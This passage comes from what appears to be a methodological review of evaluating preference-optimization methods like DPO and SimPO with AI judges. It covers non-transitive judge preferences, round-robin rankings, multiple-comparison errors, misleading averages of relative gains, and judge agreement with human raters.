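Judges may also find larger sets harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that AI judges were less accurate at picking one verified run of a research agent from a set with four to seven flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed one. Some of that drop is expected because a larger set gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently, would prefer the right answer to all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge compared any two answers less well.

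### Preferences that run in a circle

Inferring how two methods compare from their results against a common opponent assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge violates this assumption when it prefers A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. This can happen if the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, for instance accuracy when one answer contains an error and style when both are correct. It can also happen because the judge favors whichever answer comes first.

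The overall results of comparing models can form a circle even if the judge is perfectly consistent on each prompt. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, advice and story prompts. The judge ranks A above B above C on coding, B above C above A on advice, and C above A above B on stories. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for both kinds of circle among 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. They gave the judge each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged its preferences. They first counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive within four groups of three models.

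| Group of three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (large gaps) | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge who flipped a coin would produce circles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circles. GPT-3.5 Turbo comes close to that rate, and the order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was much lower, but it roughly doubled when all three models were closely matched. Variants of DPO that share a starting model and training data are probably even more closely matched, so the rate for them could well be above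 8.5%.

GPT-4 Turbo produced some non-transitive cases even on prompts where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts, so position bias was not the only cause. Having it judge each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, cut these cases by 17% to 44%. Instructing it to use a checklist of criteria reduced them only slightly, and instructions that let it reason step by step or declare ties increased them.

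At the level of whole models, Xu and colleagues found no circles among the 20 when they judged each pair in both orders, and a few when they judged each pair once in a random order. Even without a circle, a ranking can depend on the opponent. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time. Against a weak model C, A wins 60% and B wins 63%, and against a strong model D, A wins 40% and B wins 35%. The order from best to worst is D, A, B, C, with no circle, but a paper that compared A and B by their win rates against C would report B as the better model.

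Xu and colleagues checked how often the order changes by using each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept their place between any two rankings. They conclude, reasonably, that rankings against a single opponent are unreliable. But some of the reshuffling must be noise, since nearly equal models can swap places when the judgments change slightly. The percentages don't show how much is due to noise and how much to the choice of opponent.

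The same problem affects one of their examples. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. With yes-or-no verdicts on 805 prompts, a 4-point discrepancy would be about 1.5 standard errors. Their graded and repeated judgments have smaller errors, so the discrepancy may be real, but it is not large.

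### A ranking that changed with the opponent

Tsai and colleagues give an example from preference optimization itself. As noted earlier, ordinary DPO and the first iteration of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) swapped order in LC win rate when the opponent changed. The same happened with the second iteration, which the table compares with DPO and with the developers' release of the larger Llama 70B.

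| Model | LC against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4-0613 | Raw against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 37.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama 8B, DNO | 41.6% | 64.9% | 44.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B | 41.4% | 55.2% | 39.9% | 67.6% |

In LC win rate, DPO trails DNO by 4.6 points against GPT-4o but leads it by 1.5 points against GPT-4-0613. That lead is less than one standard error, so the reversal could be noise. DPO also goes from 4.4 points behind Llama 70B to 11.2 points ahead. This reversal is less likely to be noise, because the swing is more than four standard errors if LC rates have errors about as large as raw rates do.

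The reversals probably come more from the regression AlpacaEval uses to correct for length than from non-transitive preferences in the judge. The raw win rates put DPO last against both opponents. Against GPT-4-0613, the correction raises DPO's win rate by 12.3 points but lowers that of the 8B model before any of this training by 12.6 points, from 62.2% to 49.6%, even though the two models' answers have nearly the same average length (2,173 and 2,237 characters). AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model and opponent, and with only 805 judgments each, these estimates may differ widely. Either way, a paper with only one opponent would have shown only one of the two orders.

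### Round-robin tournaments

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They then estimate the strengths that make the results most likely under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s}\sum_{i\neq j} W_{ij}\,\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that model *i* beats model *j*. Xu and colleagues add up the judge's graded preferences instead of counting whole wins. The results usually appear on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

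The Bradley–Terry model can't represent cyclic preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the fit gives the three models equal strength. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit also ranks the models in the same order as their average win rate against all the others. It adds a sensible scale for the differences, and it becomes necessary when some pairs have never been compared. The remedy works by averaging over opponents, so the ranking still depends on which opponents are in the pool. Adding five near-copies of one model would give that model's peculiarities more influence on the ranking.

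Xu and colleagues tested the method by comparing its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

| Ranking of 20 models | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs out of 190 in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent, raw | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin, raw | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One opponent, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

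The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order as on Chatbot Arena minus the share in the opposite order. With length control, using a tournament instead of a single opponent corrected a net four of the 190 pairs. Controlling for length had a much larger effect, reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 35 to 17 with a single opponent.

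The variety of opponents may not explain even the four pairs. In the tournament, the judge compared each model's answers with those of 19 others, in both orders and with repeats, whereas AlpacaEval normally uses one judgment per prompt. More judgments would make a ranking more accurate even if preferences were perfectly transitive, so a fair test would give the single-opponent design the same number of judgments.

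A full round-robin of 20 models on 805 prompts needs 152,950 comparisons, against 16,100 with a single opponent, and the count grows with the square of the number of models. Xu and colleagues therefore also propose SWIM, a tournament that uses fewer comparisons to add a model to an existing ranking. Much like a binary search, it matches the new model with models near its current estimated strength and updates the estimate after each match. This takes about log₂ *M* matches for a ranking of *M* models, or five for 20 models. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was nearly the same as for the full tournament, though they ran this test without length control. For a table of nine methods, the full round-robin needs only four times as many comparisons as the usual design, which is little computation compared with training the models.

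Researchers can also extend the Bradley–Terry model to several judges. The ordinary version treats all judges alike, but *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each AI judge's reliability together with the models' strengths. The method has no correct answers to check the judges against, so it could count a bias that most of them share as reliability.

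### False positives among many comparisons

Even a well-designed comparison of many methods can produce a winner by luck. A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two methods that are equally good. Suppose someone tests 19 new variants against DPO, and all of them are exactly as good as DPO. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. A paper about one such variant could look convincing to a reader who didn't know about the other 18.

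Tests that compare each variant with DPO are not independent, because they all use the same DPO result. If all 20 results have equally large and otherwise independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 41%, but false positives tend to occur together. One unlucky DPO training run would make many variants look better, and a reader might take the number of apparent improvements as strong evidence.

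The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a 5% level with 19 tests, each test needs a p-value of 0.26% or less. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction reduces power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. To be significant, a result must now lie at least 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With the paired error of 1.7 points from the earlier example, the smallest significant gap grows from 3.3 to 5.1 points. A test that had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.8 points now has about a 42% chance. Restoring the 80% chance would take almost twice as many prompts. Many published gaps between preference-optimization methods are smaller than 5 points, so a strict correction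 would leave few of them significant on 805 prompts.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges with one another. One type of judge differed significantly from other judges in 8 of 27 comparisons, and 4 of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the 27 differences had been real, tests at the 5% level would have produced one or two false positives on average. So the correction probably removed some real differences along with any false ones.

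### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of several uncertain numbers creates a bias even if nobody runs a significance test. The top method ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive. If eight methods have the same true win rate and each is measured with an independent, normally distributed standard error of 1.7 points, the highest result will be on average 1.42 standard errors above the true rate. The apparent winner will therefore look about 2.4 points better than it is. The lowest will look about 2.4 points worse, so the table will typically show a spread of almost 5 points even though the methods are equally good.

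| Number of equally good methods | Average overestimate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 1.7 points |
| 8 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 3.2 points |

Using the same prompts for all methods reduces the overestimate, because a lucky set of prompts raises every win rate together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate for eight methods falls from 2.4 to 1.7 points.

Luck of this sort can't explain the main result of Yuan and colleagues, whose method, HyPO, came first in all twelve columns. The columns aren't independent, because each of the four starting models accounts for three of them. But even if we count each starting model only once, the chance that a particular one of nine equally good methods would come first all four times is 1 in 6,561. A systematic advantage, such as HyPO's stronger reference model, is a far more likely explanation.

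Other rankings have much less evidence behind them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks eleven models by their average score on MT-Bench, a benchmark where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10. The paper's own two methods come first and second, with 9.18 and 9.10, and DPO ties for third at 9.05. Each figure is the average of four scores, which the table gives to one decimal place. Rounding alone could shift each average by up to 0.05 points, which is the gap between second and third place.

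Researchers can avoid the selection effect by choosing the winner on one set of data and measuring its performance on another. Yuan and colleagues did so when they chose the learning rate and β. In a side experiment, however, they added an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, tried five weights for it, and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval 2. The LC win rate rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. Choosing the best of five equally good settings, each with an independent error of 1.5 points, would produce an apparent gain of about 1.7 points. The 1.8-point gain may therefore be due entirely to selection, which in this case favored a competitor of HyPO.

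## Averages of relative gains

The main results table of *SimPO* contains 200 numbers. The abstract summarizes the comparison with DPO in two, a lead of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Yuan and colleagues summarize their own table as an average relative improvement over DPO of 41.2%. Applying their formula to the SimPO table gives SimPO an average relative improvement of 31.4%, so much of the apparent difference between the two papers comes from how they summarize their results.

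### One table, several gains

The LC win rates in the SimPO table are enough to show how the usual summaries work. Let *s* be the win rate of the starting model, *b* that of the competing method (here DPO) and *w* that of the new method. Then

$$\text{difference}=w-b,\qquad \text{relative gain}=\frac{w-b}{b},\qquad \text{share retained}=\frac{b-s}{w-s}$$

The difference is in percentage points. The share retained is the fraction of the new method's improvement over the starting model that the other method also achieves.

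| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | Difference (points) | Relative gain | DPO's share of SimPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 6.4 | 42% | 51% |
| Mistral, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 5.3 | 20% | 65% |
| Llama, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 3.8 | 21% | 76% |
| Llama, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 4.4 | 11% | 76% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 25.1% | 30.1% | 5.0 | 23% | 67% |

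Another way to calculate an average relative gain is to compare the two mean win rates, 25.1% and 30.1%, which gives 20% instead of 23%. So a paper with these results could truthfully claim a gain of 5 points, 20%, 23%, "up to 6.4 points" or "up to 42%".

An "up to" figure is the largest of several measured gains, so it is biased upward. Suppose the true gain were 5.0 points for all four starting models, and each measured gain had an independent error of about 1.5 points. The largest of the four would average about 6.5 points, almost exactly the published figure. The two "up to" figures in the abstract also come from different starting models, base Mistral for AlpacaEval 2 and base Llama for Arena-Hard. On the instruct Llama model, the Arena-Hard gain is only 1.2 points.

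The SimPO abstract could have reported a larger gain, since the largest improvement over DPO in raw win rate is 9.9 points. The paper also reports SimPO's lead over the best competing method for each starting model, which ranges from 3.6 to 4.8 points in LC win rate. This is a harder test than comparing with DPO alone, and the mean lead falls from 5.0 to 4.1 points.

Some papers put a percent sign after a difference in percentage points, which makes it look like a relative gain. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a lead of 32.6% to 30.0% on Arena-Hard as "+2.6%", although the relative gain is 8.7%. The 41.2% that Yuan and colleagues report, by contrast, is a relative gain.

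### Why the weakest models count most

The mean relative gain over *n* settings is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i-b_i}{b_i}$$

Dividing by *b*ᵢ weights each point of improvement by 1/*b*ᵢ. A point gained on base Mistral, where DPO scores 15.1%, counts 2.7 times as much as a point gained on the instruct Llama model, where DPO scores 40.3%. Comparing the two mean win rates counts every point equally, so it gives the lower figure.

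*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) calls the arithmetic average of percentages always wrong, and notes that no shopkeeper would average the discounts on two items. If a $10 item is 50% off and a $100 item is 10% off, the average discount is 30%, but a customer who buys both saves only 14%. This is a good objection to averaging relative gains, but it doesn't apply to all percentages. For example, when four settings have 805 prompts each, the mean of their raw win rates equals the win rate over all 3,220 comparisons.

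The problem becomes extreme when the starting win rate is close to zero. On Arena-Hard, the base Mistral model wins 1.3% of the time before preference optimization and 16.6% after training with SimPO, a gain of 15.3 points, or 1,177% in relative terms. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the 1.3% is about half a point. A starting win rate of 1.8% would have reduced the relative gain to 822%, and 0.8% would have raised it to 1,975%.

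Even with ordinary win rates, a mean of relative gains gives the most influence to the noisiest figures. With yes-or-no judgments and a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods, the 42% gain on base Mistral has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, while the 11% gain on instruct Llama has one of about 5. For the differences in points, the order is reversed, with errors of 1.4 and 1.7. (These figures assume that LC win rates have about the same sampling error as raw ones.)

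The same thing happens in the 31.4% figure, which averages relative gains over four starting models and three win rates (LC, raw and Arena-Hard). The base Mistral model accounts for 45% of that average, and the instruct Llama model for 6%. The mean difference over the same twelve win-rate comparisons is 5.4 percentage points.

### Geometric means and log-odds

A mean of relative gains can favor either method, depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose method A wins 10% of the time with one starting model and 40% with another, while method B wins 20% with both. B's win rates are 2.0 and 0.5 times A's, so B is 25% better on average. But A's win rates are 0.5 and 2.0 times B's, so A is also 25% better on average.

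The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios, avoids this contradiction because it equals 1 in both directions. As *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) points out, the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so dividing before or after averaging gives the same result. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recommends geometric or harmonic means for leaderboards of language models.

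The geometric mean, however, is right only if equal ratios matter equally. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, proposes choosing a mean by asking what one wants to maximize and whether absolute or relative changes in it matter. The geometric mean is appropriate for relative changes, and the arithmetic mean is appropriate for absolute changes if the measurement is proportional to what one wants to maximize. By this rule, someone who cares how many prompts get a better answer should average differences in percentage points. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% count equally in a geometric mean, although the first affects one prompt in a hundred and the second affects forty.

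In the LC example, using the geometric mean hardly changes the result (23.0% instead of 23.5%), because the four ratios are fairly similar. It also doesn't solve the problem of small denominators. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's average gain over the starting models is 13.8 points, but its average relative gain is 476% with the arithmetic mean and still 289% with the geometric mean.

Relative gains also depend on whether one counts wins or losses. SimPO wins 42% more often than DPO does on base Mistral and 11% more often on instruct Llama, so the first improvement looks about four times as large. But it loses 7.5% less often on base Mistral and 7.4% less often on instruct Llama, so by losses the two improvements look about the same.

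Exchanging wins and losses reverses the sign of a difference in log-odds but leaves its size unchanged. In log-odds, SimPO's gains over DPO are 0.43 on Mistral base, 0.26 on Mistral instruct, 0.24 on Llama base and 0.18 on Llama instruct, with a mean of 0.28. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this mean corresponds to SimPO winning 57% of direct comparisons with DPO.

This is probably the best scale for judging whether a method helps weak and strong models equally, if the Bradley–Terry model fits reasonably well. But it is harder to interpret than a difference in points, and it exaggerates changes near 0% and 100%.

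### Two averages recalculated

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) propose CW-PO. They train a small model on some human preference labels, use it to label the remaining pairs, and give more weight in training to the pairs on which it is more confident. They compare CW-PO with training on human labels and with an earlier method that uses the small model's labels without the weights. The comparison covers two model families, three loss functions (DPO, IPO and rDPO, a variant for noisy labels) and three datasets.

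Afzali and colleagues report an average win-rate improvement of 4.7% over the best alternative, with GPT-4 as judge. They don't give the unit, but it can be checked from their table. Each win rate below is a mean over the three datasets.

| Models and loss function | Better alternative | CW-PO | Difference (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, DPO | 54.0% | 56.3% | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| OPT, IPO | 55.1% | 57.6% | 2.5 | 4.6% |
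| OPT, rDPO | 52.8% | 58.5% | 5.7 | 10.9% |
| Qwen, DPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 2.5 | 3.0% |
| Qwen, IPO | 81.4% | 83.6% | 2.2 | 2.7% |
| Qwen, rDPO | 82.0% | 84.4% | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| Mean | | | 2.9 | 4.7% |

The 4.7% is therefore almost certainly a mean of relative gains, and the mean gain in points is 2.9. More than a third of the 4.7% comes from one row, OPT with rDPO. Without that row, the mean relative gain would be 3.5% and the mean gain in points would be 2.4.

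The average also hides some losses. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model family, loss function and dataset, CW-PO does worse than the better alternative. The largest loss is 2.9 points, on summaries of Reddit posts with OPT and DPO, where training on human labels wins 55.7% of the time and CW-PO 52.8%. Most of the losses are small enough to be noise, but so are some of the gains, and each result comes from a single training run.

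Elsewhere, the same paper labels differences in percentage points as "relative change". An increase from 58.5% to 70.8% on another measure appears as +12.3, although the relative change is 21%. A reader who assumed the label had the same meaning throughout would misread either this table or the 4.7%.

The unit is harder to work out for P-Aligner, a small model that rewrites a user's prompt before another model answers it. In *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse rewrites. They report an average win-rate gain of 28.35% over BPO, an earlier prompt rewriter, when GPT-4 Turbo writes the answers. Win rates on the four benchmarks below are measured against GPT-4o.

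| Benchmark | Prompts | BPO: win / tie / loss | P-Aligner: win / tie / loss | Gain in wins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | 21.25 / 2.50 / 76.25 | 50.00 / 3.75 / 46.25 | 28.75 |
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 19.05 / 8.73 / 72.22 | 54.37 / 3.97 / 41.66 | 35.32 |
| Dolly | 200 | 27.00 / 13.00 / 60.00 | 68.50 / 6.50 / 25.00 | 41.50 |
| BPO Test | 200 | 22.50 / 15.00 / 62.50 | 57.50 / 12.50 / 30.00 | 35.00 |

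The mean gain in wins is 35.1 points, or 33.6 if ties count as half, and the mean relative gain is 157%. None of these equals 28.35, and no average of the four gains in wins could, because the smallest is 28.75.

The average probably includes a fifth benchmark, Arena-Hard, whose results appear only in a chart. A gain of about 1.2 points there would bring the mean of the five differences to 28.35. A gain that small would fit the paper's remark that P-Aligner helped less on Arena-Hard. Including Arena-Hard would also explain the other headline figure, a gain of 8.69% with Gemma-2-SimPO as the answering model, if the gain on Arena-Hard was 3.6 points.

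The "28.35%" is most likely a mean of differences in points that weights each benchmark equally, so the 80 Vicuna prompts count as much as the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Weighting by the number of prompts would reduce the average to about 22 points. The five results also aren't in quite the same unit, because Song and colleagues used Arena-Hard's own score instead of the share of wins against GPT-4o.

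### How much of a gain remains

Researchers often report the share of a gain retained when they replace an expensive part of a method with a cheaper one. Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which rated the answers used for training, with Llama 3.1 70B. They report in the abstract that the Llama 8B model trained this way retains 62% of the LC gain, measured with GPT-4o as the opponent. In the body of the paper, they report that the same model retains 45% against GPT-4-0613.

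| Opponent and win rate | Before training | Rated by GPT-4o | Rated by Llama 70B | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LC | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 62% |
| GPT-4-0613, LC | 49.6% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, raw | 35.5% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 94% |
| GPT-4-0613, raw | 62.2% | 74.6% | 71.8% | 77% |

The choice between LC and raw win rates matters more than the choice of opponent. Against GPT-4o, the length correction lowers the win rate by 7.3 points for the model trained on Llama's ratings and by only 2.9 for the other model, although the first writes shorter answers on average. With log-odds, the shares become 63% and 43%, so the two LC results are no closer together. Mistral, with Mistral Large as the cheaper rater, retains 82% of the LC gain against GPT-4o and slightly over 100% against GPT-4-0613.

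Shares like these are very uncertain because both the numerator and the denominator are differences between noisy win rates. If each win rate has an independent error of 1.7 points, the standard error is about 15 percentage points for the 62% and about 10 for the 45%. The gap between them could therefore be noise, and each result comes from a single training run. The four figures still rule out treating 62% as a fixed property of the cheaper rater.

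A share also loses its meaning if the gain in the denominator disappears, which can happen when the judge changes. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports that SimPO's published base Llama models scored below their starting model on Arena-Hard when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

### When an average is sound

The main reason to average is to reduce noise. SimPO's four LC gains over DPO are between 2.5 and 4.7 standard errors from zero. Their mean of 5.0 points has a standard error of about 0.8 if the four errors are independent, which puts it more than 6 standard errors from zero. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because all four comparisons use the same 805 prompts. Even so, the average is much better evidence than any single row that SimPO beat DPO in these experiments. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every row, such as a judge's bias toward one method's style.

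The average gain can also be a better estimate for an individual setting than that setting's own result. SimPO's four gains have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is less than sampling error alone would typically produce. They therefore give little evidence that SimPO helps base Mistral more than the other models, and the average of 5.0 points may be a better guess for its true gain there than the measured 6.4. This reasoning would fail if the true gains differed between settings, as they might when a method works for summaries but not for dialogue.

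The numbers in an average should be measured in the same unit and against the same kind of opponent, and readers need to know the weights. Equal weights can mislead when several columns measure nearly the same thing. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* averages three win rates and counts AlpacaEval 2 twice, as a length-controlled (LC) rate and as a raw rate. In one setting, the paper's method leads DPO by 1.0 points on LC, 0.3 on raw and 2.4 on Arena-Hard, for an average lead of 1.2. Weighting the two benchmarks equally would raise the lead to 1.5, so the double counting works against the new method here, but it could just as easily favor a new method in another comparison.

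The average also needs its own error estimate. A bootstrap can provide one by resampling the prompts and recomputing the whole average each time, but this leaves out the variation between training runs.

Finally, readers need the result for each setting, including those where the new method does worse. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports its three benchmarks separately. Its method has the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, DPO scores higher, 42.9% to 41.5%, but the 95% intervals overlap substantially. On MT-Bench, AdaDPO leads by 0.02 on a ten-point scale, which the paper does not count as a difference.

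## Combining AI judges with human raters

Averaging can't remove an AI judge's bias toward one method's style, so researchers also compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Usually the AI judges everything in the paper, a few people judge a small sample, and the researchers cite the rate of agreement as a reason to trust the AI on the rest. Some papers cite another study's agreement rate instead. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a paper on question answering, for example, relies on a result from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

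### The human study in the DPO paper

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, contains a fairly careful study of this kind. One of its main experiments compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time.

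In the human study, 25 volunteers each judged 25 pairs of summaries, though one finished too late to be counted. All were current or recent Stanford students or visitors, and most were computer scientists. The baseline was now PPO at temperature 0. It was compared with DPO and the SFT model, both at temperature 0.25, and with PPO at temperature 1, chosen to cover good, middling and poor summaries. Two people judged each of 150 DPO pairs and 100 high-temperature PPO pairs, and one person judged each of 125 SFT pairs.

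GPT-4 judged summaries with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points of the post. The concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
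| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement of people with GPT-4, simple | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of people with GPT-4, concise | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

The paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human raters, because it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. The paper uses the concise prompt for its main summarization results because that prompt's win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

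The study does give direct evidence that people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's. The 58% is a little more than two standard errors above an even split, with a standard error of about 3.4 points after accounting for the dependence between two judgments of the same pair. With either prompt, GPT-4 also ranked the three models in the same order as people did.

The evidence that GPT-4 can judge close comparisons is much weaker. The most important comparison, DPO against PPO, was fairly close, and GPT-4 rated DPO behind with one prompt and ahead with the other. With about 150 pairs, each win rate has a standard error of around 4 points, so neither differs reliably from 50%. *β-DPO* (2024), which introduced a later variant of DPO, still used the wording of the simple prompt for its own summarization win rates.

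The survey asked people the simple question, but GPT-4 came closer to their win rates when its own question asked for concision, presumably because this offset its preference for longer, more repetitive summaries. That fix may not carry over to other tasks. The human study didn't cover the paper's dialogue experiments, where GPT-4 made at least one obvious mistake. When comparing two replies to "what is 7 plus 2", it preferred "11" to a rambling reply that contained the right answer.

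### What an agreement rate leaves out

Agreement tends to be high when one side is much better. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of their judgments, so a judge that always picked temperature 0 would have agreed with them that often. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% to 86% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement that two judges with the same win rates would reach by chance, then

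$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. For the DPO pairs, kappa is about 0.33 between people and GPT-4 with the concise prompt, and 0.28 between two people. For the high-temperature PPO pairs, the corresponding values are 0.40 and 0.54. Corrected for chance, GPT-4 therefore agrees with people less than they agree with each other on the PPO pairs, although the raw agreement rates are close, at 85% and 87%.

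Matching the level of human agreement is also an easy test for an AI judge when people often disagree. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.219 between people and GPT-4. If verdicts were evenly split, that would mean agreement on about 61% of pairs. The paper still calls GPT-4 a reasonable surrogate because people agreed with each other no better.

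Differences in taste among people largely average out over many raters. But an AI judge applies the same preferences to every prompt, so its disagreements with people can all skew the results in the same direction.

### Errors that do not cancel

Let *e*⁺ be the share of judgments where the AI judge picks the tested model and people pick the opponent, and *e*⁻ the share where the reverse happens. Then

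$$W_{\text{judge}}-W_{\text{people}}=e^{+}-e^{-},\qquad 1-\text{agreement}=e^{+}+e^{-}$$

An AI judge can wrongly favor either of the two models being compared. Its agreement rate with people depends on the total number of these errors, while the error in the win rate depends on how many more favor one model than the other. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time could therefore measure the win rate exactly if its errors are evenly split, or miss it by 20 points if they all favor the same model.

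These formulas explain why, on the DPO pairs in the DPO study, GPT-4 agreed with people more often with the simple prompt than with the concise one, yet gave a less accurate win rate. With the simple prompt, it wrongly went against DPO in about 20.5% of judgments and wrongly favored DPO in 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the shares were 18.5% and 14.5%, so GPT-4 made more errors overall, but more of them canceled out in the win rate.

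A judge's errors matter most to a comparison when they differ between the two methods. People put DPO 15 points ahead of SFT in the table above, while GPT-4 put it 20 or 22 points ahead, depending on the prompt. With so few judgments, the discrepancy has a standard error of over 5 points, so it may be due to chance.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to people | 50% | 46% |
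| Judge agrees when people prefer the method | 80% | 90% |
| Judge agrees when people prefer the opponent | 80% | 70% |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 79% |
| Win rate according to the judge | 50% | 58% |

Method B is 4 points worse than A, but the judge scores it almost 8 points higher. This could happen if B wrote longer answers and the judge favored them in doubtful cases. Unequal error rates like these can reverse a gap. If the judge had been right 80% of the time in all four cases, it would only have shrunk the gap to 2.4 points, with A still ahead.

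Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two AI judges reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large graded the answers and 11.5 points less accurate when Gemma 4 31B, a model from its own family, graded them. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. On math questions the models were practically tied, but both judges put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

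These judges graded single answers as right or wrong, and the two models come from different developers, so the size of the errors is a poor guide to win rates for two variants of DPO. But the example shows that a narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out such errors, since it only describes how precisely one has measured the judge's verdicts.

### Which biases favor one method over another

Answer order is the easiest bias to neutralize. Suppose the position of the answers decides the verdict on 20% of prompts. Randomizing the order turns those verdicts into coin flips, which shrinks every gap between methods by a fifth but favors none of them. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the two answers generally changed the verdict less often when the models were far apart. This noise therefore probably affects close comparisons most, and comparisons in papers on preference optimization are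 usually close.

Length bias is a bigger problem because training methods differ in how much they lengthen answers. AlpacaEval's regression removes part of the effect, and the DPO study tried to remove it by prompting the judge to value conciseness.

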